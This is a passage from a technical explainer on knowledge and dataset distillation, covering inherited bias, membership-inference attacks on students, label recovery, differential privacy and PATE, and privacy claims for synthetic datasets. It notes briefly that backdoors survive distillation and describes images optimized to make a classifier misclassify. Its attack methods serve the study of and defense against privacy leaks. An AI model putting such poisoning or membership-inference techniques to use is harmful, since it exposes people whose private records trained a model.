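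In speech recognition, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) found that distillation narrowed demographic gaps in 21 of 27 comparisons and widened them in 4. But it measured the gaps as ratios, and every group's error rate went up. If two groups' error rates rise from 10% and 20% to 15% and 27%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.8 even though the absolute gap grows from 10 to 12 percentage points.

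### Copying mistakes

Shared mistakes are better evidence of inheritance than shared correct answers. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured the two separately in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, a study of more than 4,000 models. In their main experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights. One control was a network that started from the same weights but trained without a teacher and saw the data in a different order. The other was a student whose soft targets gave every class the same probability.

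Students often resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did. Where the resemblance was substantial, distillation usually increased agreement on the teacher's wrong answers more than on its right ones. This may be partly a ceiling effect. If a control already agrees with 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 40% of its mistakes, agreement can rise much further on the mistakes.

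Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that higher temperatures reduced the resemblance, whereas Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that they brought students' class accuracies closer to the teacher's. These measures differ, since two models can have the same accuracy on a class but misclassify different images. The loss that Mason-Williams and colleagues give also omits the $T^2$ correction, so raising the temperature would have weakened the teacher's influence relative to the labels.

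Backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave, can also survive distillation.

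## Memorized and private data that reach the student

Besides its teacher's general biases and blind spots, a student can pick up information about individual examples in the teacher's training data, even if it never trains on those examples. This weakens one argument for distillation, that it protects private data.

Suppose a hospital trains a teacher on patient records, distills it on public data and releases only the student. The student never processes a patient record, so it can learn about the patients only through the teacher's predictions on the public data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, describe this reasoning as a form of data minimization, in which the student should memorize less because it receives less private information. The hospital can also train the teacher by ordinary methods, which tend to produce more accurate models than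 methods with built-in privacy protection.

The argument assumes that a teacher's predictions on public inputs contain little information about its private training data. There is reason to doubt this, because students have learned to recognize digits from a teacher's predictions on pictures of clothing. However, those students learned what digits look like in general, which is less sensitive than whether a particular image was in the training set.

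### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the example and learns only whether the model trained on it, but that can be sensitive. If all the patients in a training set have the same disease, an attacker who learns that a person's record was in the set also learns that person's diagnosis.

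High confidence is weak evidence of membership, because a model may be confident about an easy photograph that it has never seen. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by measuring what membership does to each example. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with the example and half without it. For each half, the attacker records the logit of the correct class and fits a normal distribution to the results. If the model under attack gives the example $x$ a logit of $z$ for its correct class, the membership score is

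$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(z;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the logit averages 9 in models trained on the example and 6 in models not trained on it, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A logit of 8 is then about 4.5 times as likely if the example was in the training data.

Jagielski and colleagues adapted this attack to distillation. In the simpler version, the attacker trains only shadow teachers and applies the resulting distributions directly to the student. In the stronger version, the attacker also distills each shadow teacher into a shadow student, which requires knowing the transfer set.

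Jagielski and colleagues tested small photographs from CIFAR-10, Wikipedia text, a table of shopping records and a table of hospital records. For CIFAR-10, they removed near-duplicates and trained the teacher on 30,000 images and the student on 14,725 others. Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy, but many examples were almost as exposed in the student as in the teacher. For 5% of the examples, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital records. Some of those examples may have been barely exposed to begin with, but the researchers report that the most exposed examples often gained only marginal protection too.

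### The red parrot

To find out how the information reaches the student, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only a model's predictions on images from the transfer set, never on the example itself. In one case, the attack used predictions on ten such images to determine with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten images showed birds, and the rest were from different classes but had similar red hues.

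A teacher trained on a photograph of a red parrot apparently treats red as a slight sign of a bird, so it raises the bird logit of other red images. The student trains on those raised values. Nobody reading the transfer set would connect a red object's soft target with the parrot photograph, but an attacker can compare that target with the targets from shadow teachers trained with and without the photograph.

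The attack repeats the LiRA calculation for each transfer image and multiplies the likelihood ratios. It worked better than chance only after two changes. First, it used the logit for the private example's class (here "bird") instead of the transfer image's own class. Second, it kept only the ten or so transfer images whose logits differed most between shadow teachers trained with and without the example. So the information is mostly in one entry of a few soft targets, and averaging over everything else hides it.

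### A ceiling on the leak

However clever the attack, a student can't reveal more about its teacher's data than the teacher does. Let $M$ record whether the parrot was in the teacher's training set. If $M$ influences the student only through the soft targets, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(M; \text{student}) \le I(M; \text{soft targets}) \le I(M; \text{teacher})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Processing can destroy information about $M$ but can't create any. Membership with even odds is worth one bit, and an attack that is right 73% of the time shows that the predictions contain at least 0.16 bits. The teacher must contain at least as much.

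The inequality limits the best possible attack, but known attacks may be much weaker. Jagielski and colleagues attacked the student more successfully than the soft targets, although the student can't contain more information about the parrot than the targets do. They suggest that training interpolates between the transfer images, which makes the information easier to extract. The student also gives a prediction for the parrot itself, which the soft targets lack.

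The limit also holds only if the student has no other access to the private data. Jagielski and colleagues found that leakage increased when the transfer set contained near-duplicates of the teacher's data. Distillation also gave the transfer set little protection, because the student trains on it directly.

### Language models that reveal or recite their teacher's data

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, repeated the test with language models. They randomly divided a set of instructions and answers, giving 5,500 examples to the teacher and 5,500 to the student. They measured the attacks' success by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

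Across six distillation methods, the best attack on a student with 1.3 billion parameters had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83. Because the split was random, an attack on a student with no connection to the teacher should have scored about 0.5. Smaller students leaked less, probably because they had less capacity. The attacks were less effective when false accusations had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 5%, attacks on GPT-2 students identified only 6% to 7% of the members on average.

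Revealing that a text was in the training data is different from reciting it. Zhang and colleagues' membership attacks worked best on creative writing and brainstorming. They worked poorly on classification and on questions with a supplied passage, even though the students reproduced the most text word for word on those tasks.

Results on recitation are more reassuring. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) counted a training passage as memorized if a model given the first 50 tokens produced the next 50 exactly. The table shows the percentage of a million web passages that each model memorized.

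| Model family | Distilled student | Small model fine-tuned alone | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 3.45 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 8.90 |
| Pythia | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The Pythia teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the small model did not memorize when trained alone. The student inherited 18 of them, or 0.9%. Borkar and colleagues attribute the low rates to the training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning forces a small model to assign high probability to each actual next token, even in passages it can't model well, whereas soft targets let it stay uncertain.

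The teacher and student trained on the same passages in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about data that only the teacher saw. Exact recitation is also a demanding test, since a model that recites nothing can still reveal whether a passage was in its training data. The student inherited 50 memorized passages when it trained on the teacher's generated text, compared with 18 when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. This increase is unsurprising because Borkar and colleagues generated the text by giving the teacher the first 50 tokens of each training passage. Whenever the teacher recited the rest, the student's training data contained the memorized text itself.

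### Recovering labels that nobody could guess

Most experiments can't easily separate what a student learned about the task from what it learned about particular examples. Behrens and Zdeborová avoided this problem by giving every example a random label. No rule connects the inputs to the labels, so a teacher can only memorize them, and knowing some labels doesn't help predict the others.

Behrens and Zdeborová scattered points on a plane and randomly assigned each one to one of three classes. A small teacher network memorized the class of every point. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on hard labels were right about 30% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing. Students trained on the teacher's soft targets for the same points reached about 50%. In a version with 20 classes, accuracy was 6% with hard labels and 66% with soft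 targets.

The teacher had to bend its class boundaries around every memorized point, including those the student would never see. The teacher's probabilities at one point depend on where those boundaries lie, so they partly reflect the labels of nearby points. The hard labels in this experiment were the original random ones, which contain no information about the boundaries.

#### When the student recovers everything

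Behrens and Zdeborová worked out exactly when this can happen for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose the teacher has $d$ weights and trains on $n$ random examples, and the student receives the teacher's logits for a fraction $\rho$ of them. The student can recover every held-out label if

$$\frac{1}{\rho} \le \frac{n}{d} \le 2$$

The teacher's capacity sets the upper limit. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier with many dimensions can memorize random labels for at most about two examples per dimension. The lower limit comes from counting equations, as with the noise images. The student needs at least $d$ logits to determine $d$ weights. Both conditions can hold only if the student sees at least half of the examples.

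With 1,000 weights, 1,500 examples and $\rho = 0.8$, the student gets 1,200 logits. It can solve for the teacher's weights, which give the correct label for all 300 examples it was not trained on. With 1,000 examples, the student gets 800 logits, too few to determine the weights, and recovers the held-out labels only partially. With 2,500 examples, the student can still copy the teacher, but the teacher has not memorized all the labels. In simulations with 1,600 dimensions, the two limits on the number of examples per weight were 1.26 and 1.96, close to the predicted 1.25 and 2.

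More classes make full recovery easier. Each extra class adds weights for the student to find but also adds an entry to every soft target, so the number of examples the student needs stays roughly proportional to $d$. But the number of labels the teacher can memorize grows with the number of classes.

Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. A student could memorize its soft targets and recover some of the held-out labels, or it could find the teacher's function and recover them all. When a student trained on 65% of 100,000 examples from 100 classes, its accuracy stalled partway through training and then jumped to 100%. Just before the jump, it was about as accurate as a control student whose soft targets Behrens and Zdeborová had shuffled among examples of the same class, so until then it had apparently learned little from the details of individual targets.

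They also ran the stricter test that the missing-3 experiment lacked. When they removed all examples of one class from the transfer set, the student still did well on held-out examples of that class. When they kept those examples but set the class's entry to zero in the soft targets of all other examples, accuracy on the class collapsed. The student had been learning about the class mainly from the soft targets of other classes' examples.

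#### Memorizing a sum before understanding it

Real data usually has both patterns and exceptions, so Behrens and Zdeborová also used a task with a rule. A small transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks trained on this task first memorize their examples and learn the rule only much later. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped the training early to get teachers that had memorized 3,830 sums but got most others wrong.

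At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers did better on sums that only the teacher had memorized than on sums that neither model had seen. With enough soft targets, they got all of the memorized sums right. But they did not learn to add, and even after training five times as long as the teacher, they were only about as accurate as the teacher on new sums. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft targets are almost hard labels, the teacher's influence disappeared, and students with enough data learned to add and became more accurate than the teacher.

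Higher temperatures therefore transferred more of what the teacher had memorized, along with its failure to learn the rule. Jagielski and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. When they lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, the attack identified about a quarter as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But Borkar and colleagues found that recitation became rarer as the temperature rose. These results are compatible, because flatter targets give the student more detail about the teacher's function but train it to put less probability on any one next word.

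#### The GPT-2 test

In the last experiment, the teacher was a pretrained GPT-2 with a classifier added on top. It memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 classes. Students that started from the same pretrained model received soft targets at a temperature of 20.

| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the held-out sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
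| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. No student recovered everything. Behrens and Zdeborová did not vary the starting weights, so it is unknown how much the shared initialization contributed.

All these data are artificial, and the students received complete soft targets for examples the teacher had memorized. In the hidden-layer network, removing even the smallest entry from each target reduced the student's accuracy in cases where it would otherwise have copied the teacher. A service that returns only its top few probabilities would therefore leak less in this way. An attacker also needs the held-out input to ask for its label, but someone who knows a patient's name and wants the diagnosis already has that input.

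### Private answers shown to the teacher

On-policy distillation, a newer method, creates a different risk. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in them. Developers sometimes show the teacher a reference answer that the student doesn't see, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, asked whether the finished student reveals which records the teacher was shown during distillation. These records need not have been in the teacher's own training data.

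Checking how probable the student finds the reference answer barely works, because the student never trains to reproduce it. On one mathematics model, this attack had an AUC of 0.516. Lu and colleagues instead had the student write eight new answers, prompted with the problem and the reference answer. They scored every token with the student and with eight reference models trained without the record. For each token, they computed

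$$d = \log p_{\text{student}} - \max_k \log p_{\text{reference } k}$$

and averaged the results, giving negative values a small weight. Only 7% of the tokens in the mathematics test had a positive $d$, but among the tokens with the largest values, about 83% came from records used in training. As with the parrot, a simple average would bury the evidence.

Across fifteen student models in mathematics, medicine and programming, the mean AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each. It was about 0.75 when the attacker could see only generated text, not probabilities. These conditions favor the attacker, who has the teacher, the student's starting model, the training settings and similar data. The student also trained on the problem from each record, so the test can't show how much of the leak came from the hidden answers.

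### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy offers a guarantee against membership inference, whatever the attack. It compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. Write $P_D(S)$ for the probability that training on $D$ produces one of the models in a set $S$. A randomized training procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such set,

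$$P_D(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_{D'}(S) + \delta$$

Suppose $D$ contains the record and $D'$ does not, and let $S$ be the set of models from which an attacker would conclude that the record was in the data. The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the records that were in the data.

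Distillation can provide this guarantee if the teachers' answers are noisy enough. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced a method called PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles. They split the private data into separate parts and trained one teacher on each. For a public input $x$, each teacher votes for a class, and the student receives only the label

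$$\arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \right\}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of votes for class $j$ and $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is random noise. A single record can influence only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the noise has a scale of 20 votes and usually hides that change. A smaller $\gamma$ gives more noise and stronger privacy.

Each label has an $\varepsilon$ of at most $2\gamma$, here 0.1, and the privacy loss accumulates, so the student can be trained on only a limited number of labels. For 100 labels on handwritten digits, a general bound gives $\varepsilon = 5.80$. Papernot and colleagues lowered it to 2.04 by accounting for how little an answer reveals when the teachers overwhelmingly agree. The student, which also learned from unlabeled images, was 98.00% accurate. With about 1,000 labels on photographs of house numbers, accuracy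 was 90.66% and $\varepsilon$ was 8.19, which is a weak guarantee because $e^{8.19}$ is about 3,600.

PATE gives up much of what makes distillation useful. Each teacher has only a fraction of the data, the developer needs suitable public inputs, and the student gets a few noisy hard labels with no dark knowledge. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) reduced some of these drawbacks in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*. They used noise with fewer extreme values and withheld the ensemble's answer when the teachers disagreed, since those answers use the most privacy budget and are the least likely to be correct. Their version reached an $\varepsilon$ below 1 and worked on a character-recognition task with 150 classes.

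Lu and colleagues tested another form of differential privacy as a defense against their own attack. They trained students with LoRA, limited each record's influence on the weight updates and added noise, which gave a nominal $\varepsilon$ of about 8. The table shows each student's gain over its starting model in percentage points, followed by the attack's AUC.

| Training | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
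|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +5.00, 0.916 | +3.98, 0.966 | +0.57, 0.847 |
| LoRA | +2.50, 0.646 | +2.46, 0.787 | +0.14, 0.659 |
| LoRA with differential privacy | +1.67, 0.490 | +0.04, 0.504 | +0.07, 0.510 |

The private students reduced the attack to guessing, but in medicine and programming they had learned almost nothing from distillation.

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, so it offers much less protection against patterns that many records share. In PATE, a diagnosis in one patient's file affects only one teacher's vote, but a bias throughout the dataset would affect most of the teachers' votes and so pass to the student.

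## Synthetic training sets that look like noise

Instead of adding noise, a developer can use dataset distillation to replace private records with a few synthetic examples. Unlike knowledge distillation, this method compresses a training set and does not require a teacher. An algorithm adjusts the synthetic examples until a network trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on the original data.

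*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST into ten, one for each digit. After training on these ten images, LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified 93.76% of real test digits correctly, compared with about 99% after training on the full dataset. The ten images look like random noise but, unlike the static in the earlier transfer sets, were produced by optimization.

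### Taking the gradient through a training step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the data alone. Wang and colleagues adjust the pixels of the training images instead. Their algorithm starts with a few images of random pixels, $\tilde{x}$, each with a fixed label, and a learning rate $\tilde\eta$, which sets the size of a training step. A student with starting weights $\theta_0$ takes one step on these images:

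$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde\eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{x}, \theta_0)$$

The algorithm then computes the updated student's loss on a batch of real images, $\ell(x, \theta_1)$. The synthetic pixels affect this loss only through $\theta_1$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\, \ell(x, \theta_1) = -\tilde\eta \left[\frac{\partial}{\partial \tilde{x}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{x}, \theta_0)\right]^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(x, \theta_1)$$

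The last factor is the gradient of the real loss with respect to the student's new weights. The matrix in brackets is a second derivative, which measures how a change in each pixel would change the student's training step. The algorithm uses the product to adjust every pixel, and it adjusts the learning rate in the same way. It then resets the student's weights to $\theta_0$ and repeats with new real images. If the student trains for several steps, the algorithm computes gradients back through all of them, which takes much more memory and time.

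A student with one weight shows what this can produce. It multiplies its input by $\theta$, and in the real data the target is always three times the input, so the best weight is 3. The student starts at 0 with a learning rate of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The algorithm can choose the input $d$ of a single synthetic example, whose target is always 1. One training step gives

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - d(d\theta_0 - 1) = d$$

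With an input of 1, the student ends at a weight of 1, which is too low, so the algorithm raises the input to 3. The finished example pairs that input with a target of 1. The real rule gives a target of 9, so the example looks mislabeled, but training on it gives the student exactly the right weight.

### Why the images depend on the starting weights

The same example brings a student to a weight of 3 only if the student starts at 0. One step from a weight of $\theta_0$ leads to $3 - 8\theta_0$, so a student that starts at 0.1 ends at 2.2 and one that starts at 1 ends at −5.

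Wang and colleagues report the same problem in neural networks, where images optimized for one set of starting weights do not work well for others. They say the images look like noise because they encode a particular set of starting weights as well as the dataset.

Their remedy is to optimize the images for many random starting points at once. In the one-weight example, if the algorithm can also choose the learning rate, the only solution that works from every starting point is an input of 1/3 with a learning rate of 9. This training example obeys the real rule, since three times 1/3 is 1. Without a fixed starting point, there is no single route to encode, so the training example has to describe the task. The images that Wang and colleagues optimized for random starting weights likewise showed recognizable features of classes such as ships.

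This generality made the images less effective. The table gives test accuracy in percent for students trained on 100 images.

| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled for known starting weights | 96.6 | 54.0 |
| Distilled for random starting weights | 79.5 | 36.8 |
| Random real images | 68.6 | 21.3 |
| Full dataset | About 99 | About 80 |

On MNIST, a much simpler method beat the distilled images made for random starting weights. Wang and colleagues grouped the real digits into clusters, averaged each cluster and classified test images by the nearest average. This was 92.2% accurate with as many averages as there were distilled images.

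They also proved that, for linear regression on inputs with $D$ dimensions, a distilled set needs at least $D$ examples to reach the best solution in one step from any starting point. For inputs the size of MNIST images, that is 784 examples. A few images can therefore work only for starting points from which training behaves similarly.

Distilled images also depend on the starting weights when the network is pretrained. Wang and colleagues distilled 100 images to adapt a network from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. Accuracy was 96.2% when they knew the network's exact weights and 85.2% when they knew only how it had been trained. Training on random real digits gave 84.6%, so almost all the advantage came from knowing the exact weights. Starting weights also matter when language models pass on traits through unrelated text.

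The same algorithm can teach harmful behavior. Wang and colleagues optimized images so that a single training step on them made a well-trained classifier mistake one class for another. They optimized the images on 2,000 trained networks and tested them on others, so the attack did not require the exact weights of the target network.

### More general images

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) describes two ways to avoid computing gradients through a whole training run. Gradient matching changes the synthetic images so that the gradients they produce are closer to those real images produce in the same network, at many points in training and from many random starting weights. Distribution matching, which needs no training runs, passes both sets of images through randomly chosen networks and matches their average internal features.

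Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Turning Black Box into White Box* that trajectory matching records a network's weights as the network trains on real data. A student starts from one set of recorded weights and trains for a few steps on the synthetic images. The algorithm then adjusts the images to bring the student's weights close to a later recorded set.

These methods can start from real photographs instead of noise, which helps keep the images recognizable. They also improved accuracy. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) compared several of them on CIFAR-10. With 100 images, distribution matching reached 48.9%, trajectory matching 65.3%, and Ra-BPTT, an improved way of solving the original 2018 problem, 69.4%. The same network reached 81.5% on the full dataset.

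In 2026, Chen and colleagues cited a trajectory-matching method that lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training on its synthetic images gave 85.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original images. But the method used 10,000 synthetic images, a fifth as many as in the original training set. Distillation also takes a lot of computing, and *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) points out that it saves resources overall only if enough later training runs reuse the result.

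### More classes than examples

The original method gave each synthetic image a hard label. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, let the algorithm adjust the labels along with the pixels. With ten images and known starting weights, LeNet's accuracy on MNIST rose from 93.76% to 96.13%. With only five images for the ten digits, accuracy was 91.56%.

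The earlier averaging example, in which two soft labels produced a third class between them, extends to four classes. Suppose two training points lie 4 units apart on a line. The left one has a probability of 6/14 for class A, 5/14 for B, 3/14 for C and 0 for D, and the right one has the same probabilities in reverse order. To classify a new point, Sucholutsky and Schonlau divide each training point's label by its distance from the new point, add the results and choose the class with the largest total. The table gives the scores in fourteenths.

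| Distance from the left point | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.00 | 10.86 | 7.43 | 1.71 | A |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 4.53 | 4.00 | 2.40 | B |
| 2.5 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 4.53 | 4.00 | C |
| 3.5 | 1.71 | 7.43 | 10.86 | 12.00 | D |

Each class gets one unit of the line, although neither training point has B or C as its most likely class. Sucholutsky and Schonlau proved that two points can separate any finite number of classes in this way, but according to *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021), the classes have to lie roughly along a line. The proof also covers only this distance-based classifier. For neural networks, the evidence is the experiment with five images.

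Soft labels did not remove the dependence on starting weights. Networks trained on 100 soft-labeled images reached 98.6% accuracy on MNIST from known starting weights but averaged 82.75% from random ones, with a standard deviation of 2.75 points. Hard labels did worse from random weights, averaging 79.5% with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The gap between known and random starting weights was larger in one test on text. Six distilled "sentences" trained a question classifier to 97.8% of its usual accuracy from known starting weights but only 69.3% from random ones. These sentences were lists of numbers in the form the network uses internally, so they could encode much finer adjustments than ordinary words.

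### How much the labels contribute

Many later methods also use soft labels, usually from a network trained on the original data. This reintroduces a teacher, so some of their success may be due to knowledge distillation. Qin and colleagues tested this by replacing the synthetic images with randomly chosen real training images, which a trained network labeled.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet18 on ImageNet in percent. SRe²L, the method in the last two columns, assigns 300 soft labels to each image, one for each altered version of the image.

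| Images per class | Real, hard labels | Real, one soft label each | Real, SRe²L labels | Synthetic, SRe²L labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 20.4 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 46.8 |
| 200 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 57.0 |

With the same labeling, real images did better than synthetic ones in all three rows, so the gain over hard labels came from the soft labels. Synthetic images helped only with one image per class, raising accuracy from 1.6% to 2.9%.

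Qin and colleagues conclude that soft labels are the main reason dataset distillation works. Their results on smaller datasets support this less well. On CIFAR-10 with one image per class, Ra-BPTT reached 53.2% accuracy, while real images with soft labels reached 21.1%. With 50 images per class, the gap was still 13 points. Optimizing the images therefore helps a great deal when the dataset is small enough for the best methods to handle.

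The soft labels helped mainly because they showed which classes resemble each other. When Qin and colleagues swapped one of the most probable classes in each label with the least probable one, accuracy fell sharply. But in the earlier experiments on full datasets, handmade targets without similarity information worked nearly as well as a trained teacher's. A student with very few images probably has to learn from the labels what it could otherwise learn from more images.

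The best labels for small training sets came from teachers that were still early in training. On Tiny ImageNet, with one image per class, the best teacher had trained for only 11 passes over the data. Its most probable label for one photograph of a German shepherd was "bison", with a probability of 2%.

Qin and colleagues also kept the real images fixed and used Ra-BPTT to optimize only the labels, without training a teacher. The resulting labels most closely resembled those of a teacher stopped after about 13 passes. So, at least when the images are fixed, dataset distillation can produce roughly the same soft labels as knowledge distillation.

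### Do synthetic sets protect privacy?

Dong and colleagues argued that dataset distillation protects privacy "for free", as a side effect of making training more efficient. The synthetic images did not look like the originals, and membership inference attacks on models trained on them did barely better than guessing. They also showed that when $n$ records are distilled into $m$ synthetic examples, one record's effect on the trained model is at most of order $m/n$. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

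Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) disputed both the experiments and the theory in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*. Dong and colleagues had compared distribution matching with training on a random 1% of the private images. They reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for that baseline, where 0% means guessing and 100% means the attack is always right. But they tested the attack on the baseline using a small set of images, half of which the model had trained on, while they tested the attack on distribution matching using the whole dataset.

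The baseline discards 99% of the data and trains on the rest. When Carlini and colleagues tested it on the whole dataset too, the attack's advantage fell to 1.6%, because an attack can't easily detect private images that the model never used. The advantage against distribution matching was 1.06%, with an uncertainty of 1.20 points, so the experiment gave no evidence that distribution matching was more private than the baseline.

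They also compared distribution matching with DP-SGD, the standard method of training with differential privacy. With the same network and $\varepsilon = 8$, DP-SGD reached 61% accuracy, compared with 59% for distribution matching. DP-SGD also provides a formal privacy guarantee.

Average attack results can also hide a severe leak. Carlini and colleagues built two versions of CIFAR-10 that were identical except that one had a single image of a certain class and the other had two. An attacker could always tell which version the synthetic images came from by using models trained on those images.

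Their objection to the theory concerns the starting images. The proof covers a simplified, linear form of distribution matching. In that case, if the starting images are $s'_i$ and the private ones $x_j$, the finished images are

$$s_i = s'_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} s'_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x_j$$

The method only shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the private data. If the starting images are a random sample of the private data, the two averages are already almost equal, so the method returns private images nearly unchanged.

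Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, found a similar effect in the full methods. They mislabeled 500 CIFAR-10 images, because models tend to memorize such examples, then attacked models trained on the synthetic sets. The last column gives the percentage of members the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Starting images | Test accuracy (%) | Members identified (%) |
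|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.33 | 18.02 |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52 | 0.24 |
| Distribution matching | From another source | 75.00 | 0.18 |
| Gradient matching | Private | 84.43 | 17.74 |
| Trajectory matching | Private | 81.81 | 1.51 |
| Trajectory matching | From another source | 80.42 | 0.18 |

For distribution matching, most of the leak came from starting with private images. Trajectory matching looked much safer by this measure, but Zhao and Zhang found that some synthetic images with low attack rates were almost identical to the private originals. Anyone who received the synthetic set could see what those originals looked like. Starting trajectory matching from unrelated images avoided that problem and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. This is the most encouraging result in the table, but stronger attacks might still succeed.

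Chen and colleagues' 2026 attack uses the synthetic set itself. An attacker trains networks on it and infers from how their loss falls which distillation method and network architecture the owner used. The attacker then trains a local copy of the owner's model, which helps to identify which images were in the private data and to generate images resembling them. Chen and colleagues report success at all three stages, but they count a generated image as recovered if the owner's model assigns it to the intended class. An image of a typical cat could therefore count as recovered even if it matched no cat in the private data.

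## What survives when only sampled tokens are passed on

Dataset distillation optimizes every pixel of a training image for its effect on the student. Ordinary text from a language model is not optimized this way, and it gives the student only one token sampled from the teacher at each position.

Developers often have practical reasons to keep less than the full distribution. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, estimate that storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Developers can instead store only the few highest probabilities at each position, or just one sampled token. On average, the sampled token pushes the student in exactly the direction that the full distribution would, unlike the highest probabilities, even though it seems to contain less information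 than they do.

### The average gradient

Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution over the next token and $q$ the student's, both at temperature 1. With the full distribution as the target, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is $q_i - p_i$. With one sampled token $y$ as the target, it is $q_i - \mathbb{1}[y=i]$, where the last term is 1 if $y$ is token $i$ and 0 otherwise. The teacher produces token $i$ with probability $p_i$, so

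$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[q_i - \mathbb{1}[y=i]\big] = q_i - p_i$$

The same is true of the student's weights $\theta$. Backpropagation multiplies the slope for each logit by $\nabla_\theta z_i$, which does not depend on the token that was drawn. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta(-\log q_y)\big] = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\nabla_\theta z_i = \nabla_\theta H(p, q)$$

Sampling adds noise to each training step but leaves the average step unchanged. Menon and colleagues explain soft targets in the same way, treating a hard label as one random draw from the true class probabilities.

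The result extends to whole texts. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so for a text $y$ sampled from the teacher,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\sum_j H\big(p(\cdot\,|\,y_{<j}),\, q(\cdot\,|\,y_{<j})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$. The left side is ordinary training on the teacher's text. The right side is distillation with full distributions, applied to contexts that the teacher wrote. On average, the two give the same gradient.

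The equality holds for a single step with freshly drawn tokens. If a student trains on the same text several times, it has already adapted to those particular tokens after the first pass and can memorize chance patterns in them that full distributions don't contain.

### Decoding choices that change the average

Suppose the teacher gives the next digit probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "6" and 0.1 for "9", and the student already matches these probabilities exactly. Training should then leave the student unchanged. The table shows the average slope for each logit and the probabilities at which training would settle. A positive slope means training lowers the logit.

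| What the student receives | Average slope for 4, 6, 9 | Where training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| One token, temperature 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| One token, temperature 2 | 0.13, −0.03, −0.09 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |
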